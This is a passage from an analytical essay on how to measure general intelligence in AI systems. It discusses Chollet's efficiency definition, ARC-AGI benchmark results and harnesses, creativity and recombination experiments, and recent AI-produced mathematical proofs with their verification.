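### Abilities that developers can add

A dissociation shows that a system can have one ability without another when it is tested, but not that the missing ability will stay missing. GPT-4 wrote fluently but scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme. GPT-5 scored much higher, so developers were able to add the reasoning that fluency hadn't guaranteed.

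Therapy after a stroke is slow and often only partly successful, whereas a developer can train a model on a million more examples or give it a tool. GPT-5 played the hard box search almost perfectly once it had the text as well as the images. Whether such an ability belongs to the model or to the whole system may matter to a philosopher, but it will matter less to someone who can always give the model the text.

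Models that write fluently but lack other abilities undermine the inference from good prose to general intelligence, but they hardly weaken the constitutive claim that having a wide range of abilities is general intelligence. If having the range is enough, it doesn't matter whether the abilities are separable or whether a developer had to add them one at a time.

Whether each gap in a model's abilities needs its own repair greatly affects how well a wide range of abilities supports a claim of general intelligence. If each gap does, the range mostly reflects which gaps the developers have already noticed. Two models could show the same dissociation between fluency and another ability today, even though one would need a million examples to acquire the missing ability and the other would need three.

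## Experiments on learning unfamiliar tasks

Two models can reach the same test score after very different amounts of practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet based his definition of intelligence on this difference and designed a set of puzzles to measure it.

### Skill that developers can buy

Developers can make a program skilled at a task without making it good at learning. They can build in knowledge of the task, or they can train the program on so many examples that almost nothing in the test is new. With enough money, they can do the same for a thousand tasks. Chollet concludes that unlimited built-in knowledge or practice can produce high skill at any number of tasks with little or no ability to generalise. Block's machine is the extreme case, since its programmers supplied every reply in advance.

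If Chollet is right, the constitutive claim is false, because a system could have a wide range of abilities and hardly any intelligence. A weaker form of the evidential claim still holds. Nobody has unlimited data, so a system that does well at a great many tasks after limited training must be generalising to some extent.

Chollet's alternative is *skill-acquisition efficiency*, or how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. In simplified form,

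$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of} \; \frac{\text{skill gained} \times \text{difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the useful knowledge the learner brings to the task, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Difficulty here means how far the test departs from what the learner has practised, so reciting memorised answers gets no credit. Chollet's full version measures these quantities in bits of information and also weights each task by how much we value skill at it.

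Suppose two people learn a new card game and both reach a skill of 0.8 out of 1. In some arbitrary unit, the difficulty is 100 and each started with priors of 50. One of them played 10 games and the other played 10,000:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 100}{50 + 10} \approx 1.33 \qquad \frac{0.8 \times 100}{50 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.008$$

The two players are equally good, but the first learned about 170 times as efficiently. If we discover that she had already played 2,000 games of something very similar, her priors rise to 2,050, and she learned only about five times as efficiently. So we need to know learners' histories to compare them, and outsiders know little about what a commercial language model was trained on.

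Chen and colleagues are right that a chess master who learned slowly can play as well as one who learned quickly, but their learning speed would matter if you had to choose one of them to learn bridge by next month. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. The doubt seems reasonable, because an elderly judge who takes months to learn a new computer system but writes excellent judgments in hard cases is surely intelligent.

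### One puzzle from ARC-AGI-1

Each puzzle in Chollet's original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

In one of the public puzzles, the grids contain green squares on a black background. In the first pair, six green squares form two overlapping diamonds, each with a single black square in the middle, and both middle squares turn yellow. Other pairs have larger green outlines. Areas enclosed by green turn yellow, while areas with a gap in the outline stay black. So the rule is to fill in whatever the green encloses. The first pair also shows that squares touching only at their corners can close an outline, since that is how the green squares around each middle square touch.

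The puzzle requires only basic ideas such as inside and outside, not language or facts about the world. Chollet wanted people and machines to start with similar prior knowledge, so that a difference in their scores would reflect how well they learn.

Programs made slow progress on these puzzles for about five years. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). It made 6 attempts at each of 100 puzzles, at a total cost of $2,680, or about $27 a puzzle. With 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and 172 times as much computing, it scored about 87.5%. If the price had risen in proportion to the computing, each puzzle would have cost about $4,600.

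ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the grids but combined more rules in each puzzle. A harder version of the green puzzle might use a different colour for each size of enclosed area and then rotate the whole picture. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that o3 scored 3.0%, and the winner of that year's competition scored 24.03%. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5%. ARC Prize's published results now put GPT-6.2, from November, at 95.8%.

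### Games without instructions

The third version came out in March 2026 and replaced the grids with turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games test whether the player can explore, form a model of the environment, infer the goal and plan.

The game tu93 is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to work out what she controls and where to go by trying moves and seeing what changes. She must then learn how to deal with the guards and time her moves around the patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played the game when it could write and run its own code. Astra wrote a program to find routes, then another with rules for combat and a third to predict the patrols. A fourth compared Astra's predictions with what happened on the screen. This last program is a good sign of learning,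 because a failed prediction means that Astra has misunderstood a rule.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes. For each level, ARC Prize uses the median number of actions among the people who completed it, drawn from about 500 members of the public, and a system that needs more than this loses marks. The test's 2025 preview penalized blind search less. It ranked entries by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties, and *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) calculates that an entry could take up to 96,000 steps in one game. With that many steps, a program can make a lot of progress by recording every screen it reaches and trying actions it hasn't yet tried there.

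People can solve every game, but a typical person need not score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from play records that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but this one is plausible because some people give up and others wander about.

A model plays through a *harness*, the software that shows it the game and passes back its moves. ARC Prize now reports results from two of them. The *standard harness* is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The *provider adapter* uses the company's own features for preserving the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarising a long history. These are some of the main results from ARC Prize and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

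| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

(ARC Prize's list doesn't label the 97.7%. It is presumably an adapter score, since the list gives the adapter scores of the other recent models.)

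### Memory, search and outside help

OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that the model, and not the companies' software, is solving the games, despite the difference between the two columns. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part of that record. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deleted history with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced a sixth as much text.

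Neither change gave Sol any information about the games. Under the official harness, Sol was like a chess player who forgets after each move why she made it. She would play badly, but that wouldn't show she couldn't learn chess.

Astra's results also suggest that memory matters more than how long the model thinks. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% using the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the standard harness. With effort set to "none", the model presumably had little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit probably came from a fuller record of the game.

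ARC Prize still has a good reason to keep the standard harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the foundation's reply that avoiding provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under standard conditions. But someone buying the product gets the memory features along with the model, so they should care more about the adapter score.

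Other harnesses provide more than memory. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that the SDK raised Claude Opus 5's score from an official 30.16% to 99.95%, but this is a vendor's report on its own product. Astra wrote its maze programs with a code interpreter that the human testers didn't have, so ARC Prize treats that run as the combined performance of a model and its tools. Still, Astra wrote the maze program itself after seeing the maze, which is very different from being given one by an engineer who already knew the game.

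Search is harder to classify. The best systems in the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 used what ARC Prize (2025) calls refinement loops. For the green puzzle, such a system might guess a rule, apply it to the example grids, see where the result is wrong, change the rule and try again. ARC Prize even says that "refinement is intelligence". People do solve puzzles by correcting their guesses, and a system that does this is learning something about the puzzle. But the method depends on examples that immediately show when a rule is wrong, whereas an office assistant that misunderstands what a client wants may not find out for weeks.

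### Practice on the same kind of test

ARC Prize keeps most of its test material secret, so a company can't train a model on the answers, but it can still train the model on thousands of similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that even carefully made sets of fixed puzzles can become vulnerable to this kind of training as developers produce data aimed at them.

The best evidence for this worry is Faisal's report that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, about twelve times what o3 had scored. The small model presumably couldn't write a letter or explain a tax form, so it is hard to see how it could have more general intelligence than o3. It had probably learned how puzzles of this type tend to work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a similar objection, that the benchmarks may measure aptitude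 for one class of abstract puzzle.

Good results on one version also failed to carry over to the next. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 on the second version, by 92.5% to 90.4%, but far behind it on the third. Sol's trouble with memory explains some of that gap, but if ARC-AGI-2 measured a general ability to learn, its scores should have predicted the gap better. However, every model on ARC Prize's list that scored above 11% on the third version scored at least 83.9% on the second.

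Practice on similar games could also explain some of Astra's success. ARC-AGI-3 had been public for over five months by September, with 25 demonstration games that developers could imitate. But a model that had practiced on similar games would still have to discover the rules of a secret game, and Astra did so quickly. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected even a model that solved the games to need much more exploration than people do.

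Astra's notes are consistent with real learning too. In another game, s5i5, it invented a shorthand for the parts it could move, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", and used it to plan several moves ahead. OpenAI also cites an anecdote from outside the benchmark, in which the writer Ethan Mollick showed GPT-5.6 Sol winning a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. Sol could have read a great deal about the first *Slay the Spire*, though, so it probably had a lot of relevant knowledge before playing the sequel.

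The best models can probably now learn the rules of a new game from a modest number of moves, though practice on similar games may account for part of their speed. ARC Prize points out that the games also have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, so the same move in the same situation always has the same result and there is a definite way to win. At work, a new employee can take the same approach with two clients and get different results.

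A model's first attempt at a new kind of test is better evidence than its later scores, because developers have had no chance to prepare for the format. First scores have been poor, with o3 at 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 and the best model at 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, although the standard harness made ARC-AGI-3 harder. But later models did well after about five years on ARC-AGI-1, a little over one year on ARC-AGI-2 and about six months on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch a fourth version in early 2027. The first scores on that version should be more informative than another 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

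Chollet has proposed a practical test for AGI. Marcus quotes him as saying that AGI will have arrived when it is no longer easy to come up with problems that ordinary people can solve without training but AI models can't. Each benchmark version that AI models solve makes such problems somewhat harder to invent, at least as puzzles and games.

### Efficiency in moves, money and knowledge

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) uses Chollet's definition to argue that general intelligence is a matter of degree, because a more efficient learner can apply its ability to a broader range of skills. Skill-acquisition efficiency may therefore seem to provide the single scale that breadth could not.

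However, a learner can save one resource while wasting another. Astra needs fewer moves than the median person who completes a level, but it costs more. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts the whole benchmark at a little over 150 games. Even if Astra had played 150 games for that price, each would have cost about $125, or about ten times as much as a person.

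ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a human brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game if bought as electricity. Comparing that with Astra's bill would be unfair, because the price of using a model also has to cover chips and buildings. The fees are a better comparison, though they depend on wages and on what OpenAI charges.

Prior knowledge is the hardest resource to compare. Astra has trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The games are supposed to make most of that irrelevant by relying only on basic ideas such as objects and movement, but experience of other video games and their rules may still help. The benchmark counts the moves a model makes in the new game but not what it learned before. Chollet's ratio includes prior knowledge but has no term for computing or money, so a system that computes for a week before each move can be as intelligent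 by his definition as one that answers immediately.

Test conditions can also change how the models rank. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% with the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra scores slightly higher with the adapter. A single model's score can also vary widely with its reasoning effort. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, and it did better with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* sensibly plots a model's results as connected points, one for each level of effort.

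Chollet's definition also averages over tasks, so someone still has to choose how to weight them. How efficiently a system learns probably predicts its performance on an unfamiliar task better than how many tasks it can already do. Which system is most efficient depends on which resource is scarce. A laboratory where each experiment costs a million dollars should choose the system that needs the fewest trials, but a games company that can replay a level for free should choose the cheapest system.

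## Experiments on recombination and new ideas

A cook with 100 ingredients can put together a huge number of dishes:

$$\binom{100}{2} = 4{,}950 \text{ pairs} \qquad \binom{100}{3} = 161{,}700 \text{ triples}$$

Nearly all the three-ingredient combinations would be worthless, like anchovy, custard and gin. Tasting them all at one a minute, without a break, would take 112 days, and there are about 17 trillion combinations of ten ingredients. So a cook or a computer program can easily make something new by recombination, but finding the few combinations worth eating is much harder, especially without tasting the rest.

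The psychologist Donald Campbell built a general theory of creative thought on this difference in *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960). He argued that gaining new knowledge requires a source of variation, a consistent way to select among the variants, and a way to keep the ones selected. In evolution, mutation, survival and inheritance play these roles. Campbell called the variation "blind", meaning that it occurs without foreknowledge of which variants will work. Blind variation need not be random, as when a man tries every key on a ring in order.

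One objection is that experts rarely search blindly. A mathematician who needs an inequality starts with methods that have worked on similar problems. Campbell answered that she knows those methods from earlier trials, her own or other people's, so her guided search depends on past selection. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because one can trace almost any good guess to an earlier blind one.

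A language model benefits from a great deal of selection in Campbell's sense, because its training text consists largely of things that somebody thought worth writing down. Its suggestions for dinner are therefore far better than random triples. We might expect this selection to help most with combinations that resemble ones people have already kept, and less with combinations that nobody has judged.

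### Combining, exploring and transforming

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden described a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. She distinguished three kinds of creativity. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a poet compares a marriage to a siege. *Exploratory* creativity finds new things within an existing set of rules, such as a strong chess opening that nobody had played. *Transformational* creativity changes the rules so that people can have ideas they could not have had before. Nineteenth-century mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and developed new geometries.

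Boden also separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A schoolgirl who works out for herself that there is no largest prime number has done something creative, even though Euclid proved it first. This distinction is hard to apply to a language model because outsiders usually can't tell whether an idea was in its training data.

Some economists think that all invention is combination. In 1911, Joseph Schumpeter defined economic development as carrying out "new combinations", and W. Brian Arthur argued in *The Nature of Technology* (2009) that every technology is built from earlier ones. A jet engine joins a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine. Even a transformation can look like recombination at a finer scale, since non-Euclidean geometries kept most of Euclid's assumptions and used the ordinary methods of proof.

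The scientific record offers some support for this. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Brian Uzzi and colleagues analysed the references of 17.9 million papers. Papers that combined mostly conventional pairs of sources with a few very unusual ones were the most likely to become highly cited, at nearly twice the average rate. Unusual pairs alone raised the likelihood much less.

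If this view is right, the charge that language models "only recombine" proves little, because it would apply equally to Schumpeter. But the view can easily become trivial. Every English novel recombines the same 26 letters, whether or not the novelist is original. To make a claim that an experiment could refute, we have to specify the parts, how unfamiliar the arrangement is, and whether the person or program can tell good arrangements from bad ones.

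### Joining known parts

The simplest experiments fix the parts and the correct answer in advance. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained neural networks to turn commands into sequences of actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "walk left" becomes a left turn followed by a step. A small vocabulary produces about 20,000 possible commands.

After training on a random 80% of the commands, the networks got 99.8% of the rest right, but those closely resembled commands in training. In a harder test, Lake and Baroni trained a network on the command "jump" alone and on every kind of command for walking, running and looking, then tested it on commands such as "jump twice". It got 0.08% right. A person who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately knows how to dax twice. Another network, trained on commands that needed at most 22 actions, got only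 13.8% of longer ones right.

These results are now dated, but they show that a system can succeed almost perfectly on one kind of new combination and fail almost completely on another, a difference that was hidden when both kinds were simply called "new".

Lake and Baroni later showed that the failure wasn't inherent in neural networks. In *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network* (2023), they invented a small language in which "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean repeating the preceding item three times, so that "dax fep" meant three red circles. After seeing 14 examples, 25 people interpreted longer phrases with about 81% accuracy. A network with only about 1.4 million adjustable numbers got about 82%, and GPT-4 got at most 58%.

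Lake and Baroni had trained the small network on a long series of such languages, in which the same words kept changing their meanings. The network could not succeed by memorising what "dax" meant, so it had to learn to work out meanings from a few examples. It also made many of the same mistakes as people, though this is less impressive because Lake and Baroni included such mistakes in its training. A network trained with the same method got over 99% of the "jump" commands right, but failed completely on commands longer than those in training.

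Large language models have overcome that obstacle. Denny Zhou and colleagues (2022) showed that a model from OpenAI could interpret 99.7% of the longer commands when its prompt included 14 worked examples and instructions to break each command into parts. People supplied the method of breaking commands down, but the model didn't need thousands of practice commands.

Recombination is harder to test in ordinary writing, because nobody can search all the text a model was trained on. *Skill-Mix* (2023), by Dingli Yu, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, used a test with too many possible combinations for training text to cover. It listed 101 skills, such as using a metaphor or showing self-serving bias, and asked models to write a few sentences on a given topic that showed several of the skills at once. There are about 79 million ways to choose five skills from 101, and with 100 topics the total is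 nearly 8 billion. Most of these combinations are very unlikely to appear in any training text, yet GPT-4 could often combine five skills. The main weakness is that language models did the grading, and they may misjudge whether a passage shows a skill such as self-serving bias. The counting argument also rules out only copying, since a model could write such passages by applying five familiar skills one after another.

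A 2025 experiment by Lifan Yuan and colleagues controlled the training as well. They gave a model several operations on strings of text, each with a meaningless name, and made sure it could do each one separately. They then rewarded it for correct answers to problems that required applying one operation to the result of another. After practising chains of two operations, the model could also do some longer chains. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems didn't have this effect. This suggests that combining known skills is itself a skill that a model can learn, and that reliable feedback on whether it succeeded helps it learn this.

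### Fluency, flexibility and originality

Each item in the experiments with commands has one right answer. In 1950 the psychologist J. P. Guilford urged his colleagues to study creativity, and he later developed tests with no single right answer, such as listing uses for a tin can. E. Paul Torrance published a widely used set of such tests in 1966.

Scorers count the ideas for fluency, and also measure *flexibility*, the number of different categories the ideas fall into, and *originality*, how rare they are. A child who suggests holding pencils, brushes and pens in the can scores three for fluency but one for flexibility, while a child who suggests a pencil holder, a drum and a biscuit cutter scores three for both.

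The three scores aren't independent. Someone who lists forty uses has more chances to give a rare one than someone who lists five. Paul Silvia and colleagues (2008) cite a median correlation of 0.88 between fluency and originality on Torrance's verbal tests. A program that can keep producing answers will therefore have an advantage in originality, unless the scorer corrects for the number of answers.

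Language models do well on these tests. In a comparison by Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini (2023), chatbots on average gave more original uses for everyday objects than 256 people did, though the best human answers matched or beat the chatbots' best. Many poor or very ordinary answers lowered the human average. The models' training data also presumably included many lists of unusual uses for common objects, so an answer that was rare among the people tested may already have appeared in that data.

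*Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), by Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, has a much larger human sample of 100,000. The task is to name ten words that are as different from one another as possible. The score uses the first seven valid words and a table that places each word at a point in space, so that words used in similar contexts lie in similar directions:

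$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{21} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \cos(v_i, v_j)\right)$$

Here $v_i$ is the position of word $i$, and 21 is the number of pairs among seven words. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, but the more creative half of the participants had a higher average score than any of the models.

The models also repeated the same words across lists. GPT-4 included "microscope" in about 70% of its lists and "elephant" in about 60%, whereas the most common human choice, "car", appeared in 1.4% of the human lists. GPT-4's lists could therefore each be very varied and still resemble one another.

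### Many outputs with few ideas

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The 1,250 answers fell into two main groups, a larger one saying that time is a river and a smaller one saying that it is a weaver. Models from different companies produced much the same ideas, so asking a second model would often have given the same idea again. A test that scores one answer at a time cannot detect this sort of repetition.

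When many people take ideas from language models, their work can become more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories, some of them with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with up to five of these ideas about 8% more novel than those written without any, but the stories written with GPT-4's help were also more similar to one another. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025) report a brainstorming experiment in which people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Nine of those who used ChatGPT independently named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

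The repetition may not matter to a writer with one story to finish, but it matters to a publisher who reads a thousand stories to find ten, because the publisher needs variety to select from.

Part of the problem comes from training and prompting. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people who rate answers for training tend to prefer familiar text, which pushes models towards typical answers. When they asked a model to list several possible answers with a probability for each, its creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. The models evidently had more ideas available than they usually produced, though more variety doesn't necessarily mean more good ideas.

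### Research ideas before and after the work

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto tested whether models can produce ideas that experts value. They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text, and 49 of them each wrote a research idea on one of seven topics. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. Another program then rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style so that reviewers couldn't easily recognise the source.

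Reviewers rated novelty from 1 to 10. The human ideas averaged 4.84 and the model's 5.64, a statistically significant difference. The model's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, though that difference could have been due to chance.

The comparison was perhaps a little unfair to the people. Most of them thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it only around the middle of their past ideas. The model's ideas also needed heavy selection, since only about 200 of the 4,000 short ideas it generated for each topic were distinct. The reviewers were not very reliable either. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviews to pick out the best and worst ideas, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

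In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out the ideas, some from people and some from the model. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than those for human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. On several measures, the human ideas ended up scoring higher.

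With only 43 projects, it is uncertain whether the human ideas were better in the end. The larger drop for the model's ideas is better established, and it is good evidence that they had looked better than they were. A proposal can leave out the reasons why it won't work, such as a baseline that already does the job or a data set that doesn't exist, and whoever carries it out soon runs into them. The model was from 2024, so the size of the gap may be quite different now. The experiment also shows that selecting ideas can take far more work than producing them, since carrying out one idea took a researcher more than 100 hours and the model could produce another in seconds.

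### New mathematics

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that models can produce valuable new ideas, though one early claim was false. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems, corrected him. Bloom listed a problem as "open" when he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

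A test introduced in September 2026 avoids this mistake. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom chose the 68 problems he thought most significant and difficult from the 652 still open on his site. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs, so that a computer can check every step. It gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

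GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It disproved one statement with a counterexample, for $218, and proved another for $247. The other four models tested solved none. When Epoch AI gave Astra larger budgets and more attempts, it solved three more, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Astra solved its first two problems in all ten attempts at them, so those successes were not luck. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed.

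Astra's result of two out of 68 understates what it can do, because translating a proof into Lean can take far more work than finding it. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to include a derivation of a deep result that the paper could cite. Progress on the 68 problems has since been fast. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 as solved, by people or AI, as of 29 October, with many of the solutions coming from one OpenAI release.

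OpenAI announced that release, which came from an unreleased model, on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 722 papers on 372 open problems. They report that OpenAI claims to have solved 63% of the problems completely and special cases of another 27%. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. They estimate, very roughly, that this much computing costs $100 to $1,000.

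OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The 372 are about 9% of those, but this isn't quite a success rate, because IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the company published the results it judged significant enough. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the failures too. He is also cautious about its statement that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that he told Scientific American such claims should count as unverified until other people can run the model.

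### What has been verified since

Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, so specialists still have to check the rest, and some of them find the papers nearly unreadable. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that the day after the release, OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others, because an argument in one of the three had a sign error and the other two relied on that argument. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

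Several of the largest claims are better supported. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. The hypothesis says that all of them have a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. One of the October papers proves that none has a real part above 7/8, whereas earlier mathematicians had excluded only a thin region that kept narrowing. Leech and colleagues report that the proof is written in Lean, that someone outside OpenAI has replicated the check, and that the formal statement is only nine lines long, which leaves little room for it to differ from the intended claim.

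On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the whole hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs. If the proof is right, it also confirms the October result about the zeta function, because if all the points have a real part of 1/2, none can have a real part above 7/8. Alpöge worked with the model, though, so the proof doesn't show what Claude would have done alone.

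OpenAI has also claimed to have solved part of another famous problem, which asks for a rigorous foundation for Yang-Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. On 10 November, a committee of five physicists said it was satisfied that the model's Lean code, about a million lines, corresponded to the problem. The committee said "we do not claim to fully understand" the accompanying 1,147-page proof written in ordinary language, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

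### Recombination at the level of a Fields Medal

The October result on the zeta function greatly impressed mathematicians. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, wrote that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". Yet according to Leech and colleagues, the paper contains a new sieve, a tool for sifting out numbers, and presents its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. In Boden's terms, that sounds mostly like combination. The Yang-Mills proof similarly builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s.

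So a critic could accept that the models recombine known methods and still have no reason to expect minor results. A system limited to familiar arrangements should have failed at problems like these, since the best human specialists knew the methods and hadn't managed to combine them.

It is less clear whether the models have changed the rules of a field. Only 21% of the October results are counterexamples, so the model was not mainly searching for odd cases that people had overlooked. But Witten thinks a solution to the other half of the Yang-Mills problem, which has no earlier programme to build on, is probably far off. Terence Tao of UCLA said in March that mathematicians were fairly sure the Riemann hypothesis would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The new proof may contain either, but it is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet.

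People sometimes also dispute where the ideas came from. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who were working on the problem, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Checking that a proof is correct can't settle such a dispute, because its correctness doesn't depend on who thought of it.

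### What a proof checker supplies

Lean gives Campbell's theory an almost perfect selector, and a little arithmetic shows how much that is worth. Suppose that a model makes 100 independent attempts at a problem and each has a 2% chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

A checker that accepts only correct proofs will find it. Now replace the checker with an expert who accepts 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. On average there are 2 good answers and 98 bad ones, so the expert accepts 1.8 good answers and 9.8 bad ones:

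$$\frac{1.8}{1.8 + 9.8} \approx 0.16$$

Only about one in six accepted answers is any good. The reviewers of research ideas agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance, so they were probably worse at selecting than this expert.

A checker also tests only whether a proof is correct, however plausible or elegant it looks, so it will reject an elegant argument with a sign error. A model can use the checker while it works, since Lean reports which step has failed, whereas a novelist may not learn that a chapter was a mistake until the book is reviewed. Developers can presumably also train models on the results, as Yuan and colleagues did with their strings of text.

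The checker can't be the whole explanation, however. More than half of the October results had no Lean proof when OpenAI released them, and if Sutherland is right that most will turn out to be correct or fixable, the model must be fairly good at judging its own arguments in ordinary mathematical language. If OpenAI's account of one prompt to one agent is true, most of the selection also took place within a single line of work, much as a mathematician discards most of her bad ideas before writing anything down.

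Lean also leaves some of the selection to people. In an article on ten earlier OpenAI results, SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement captures the open problem and judge whether the result matters. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier-Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

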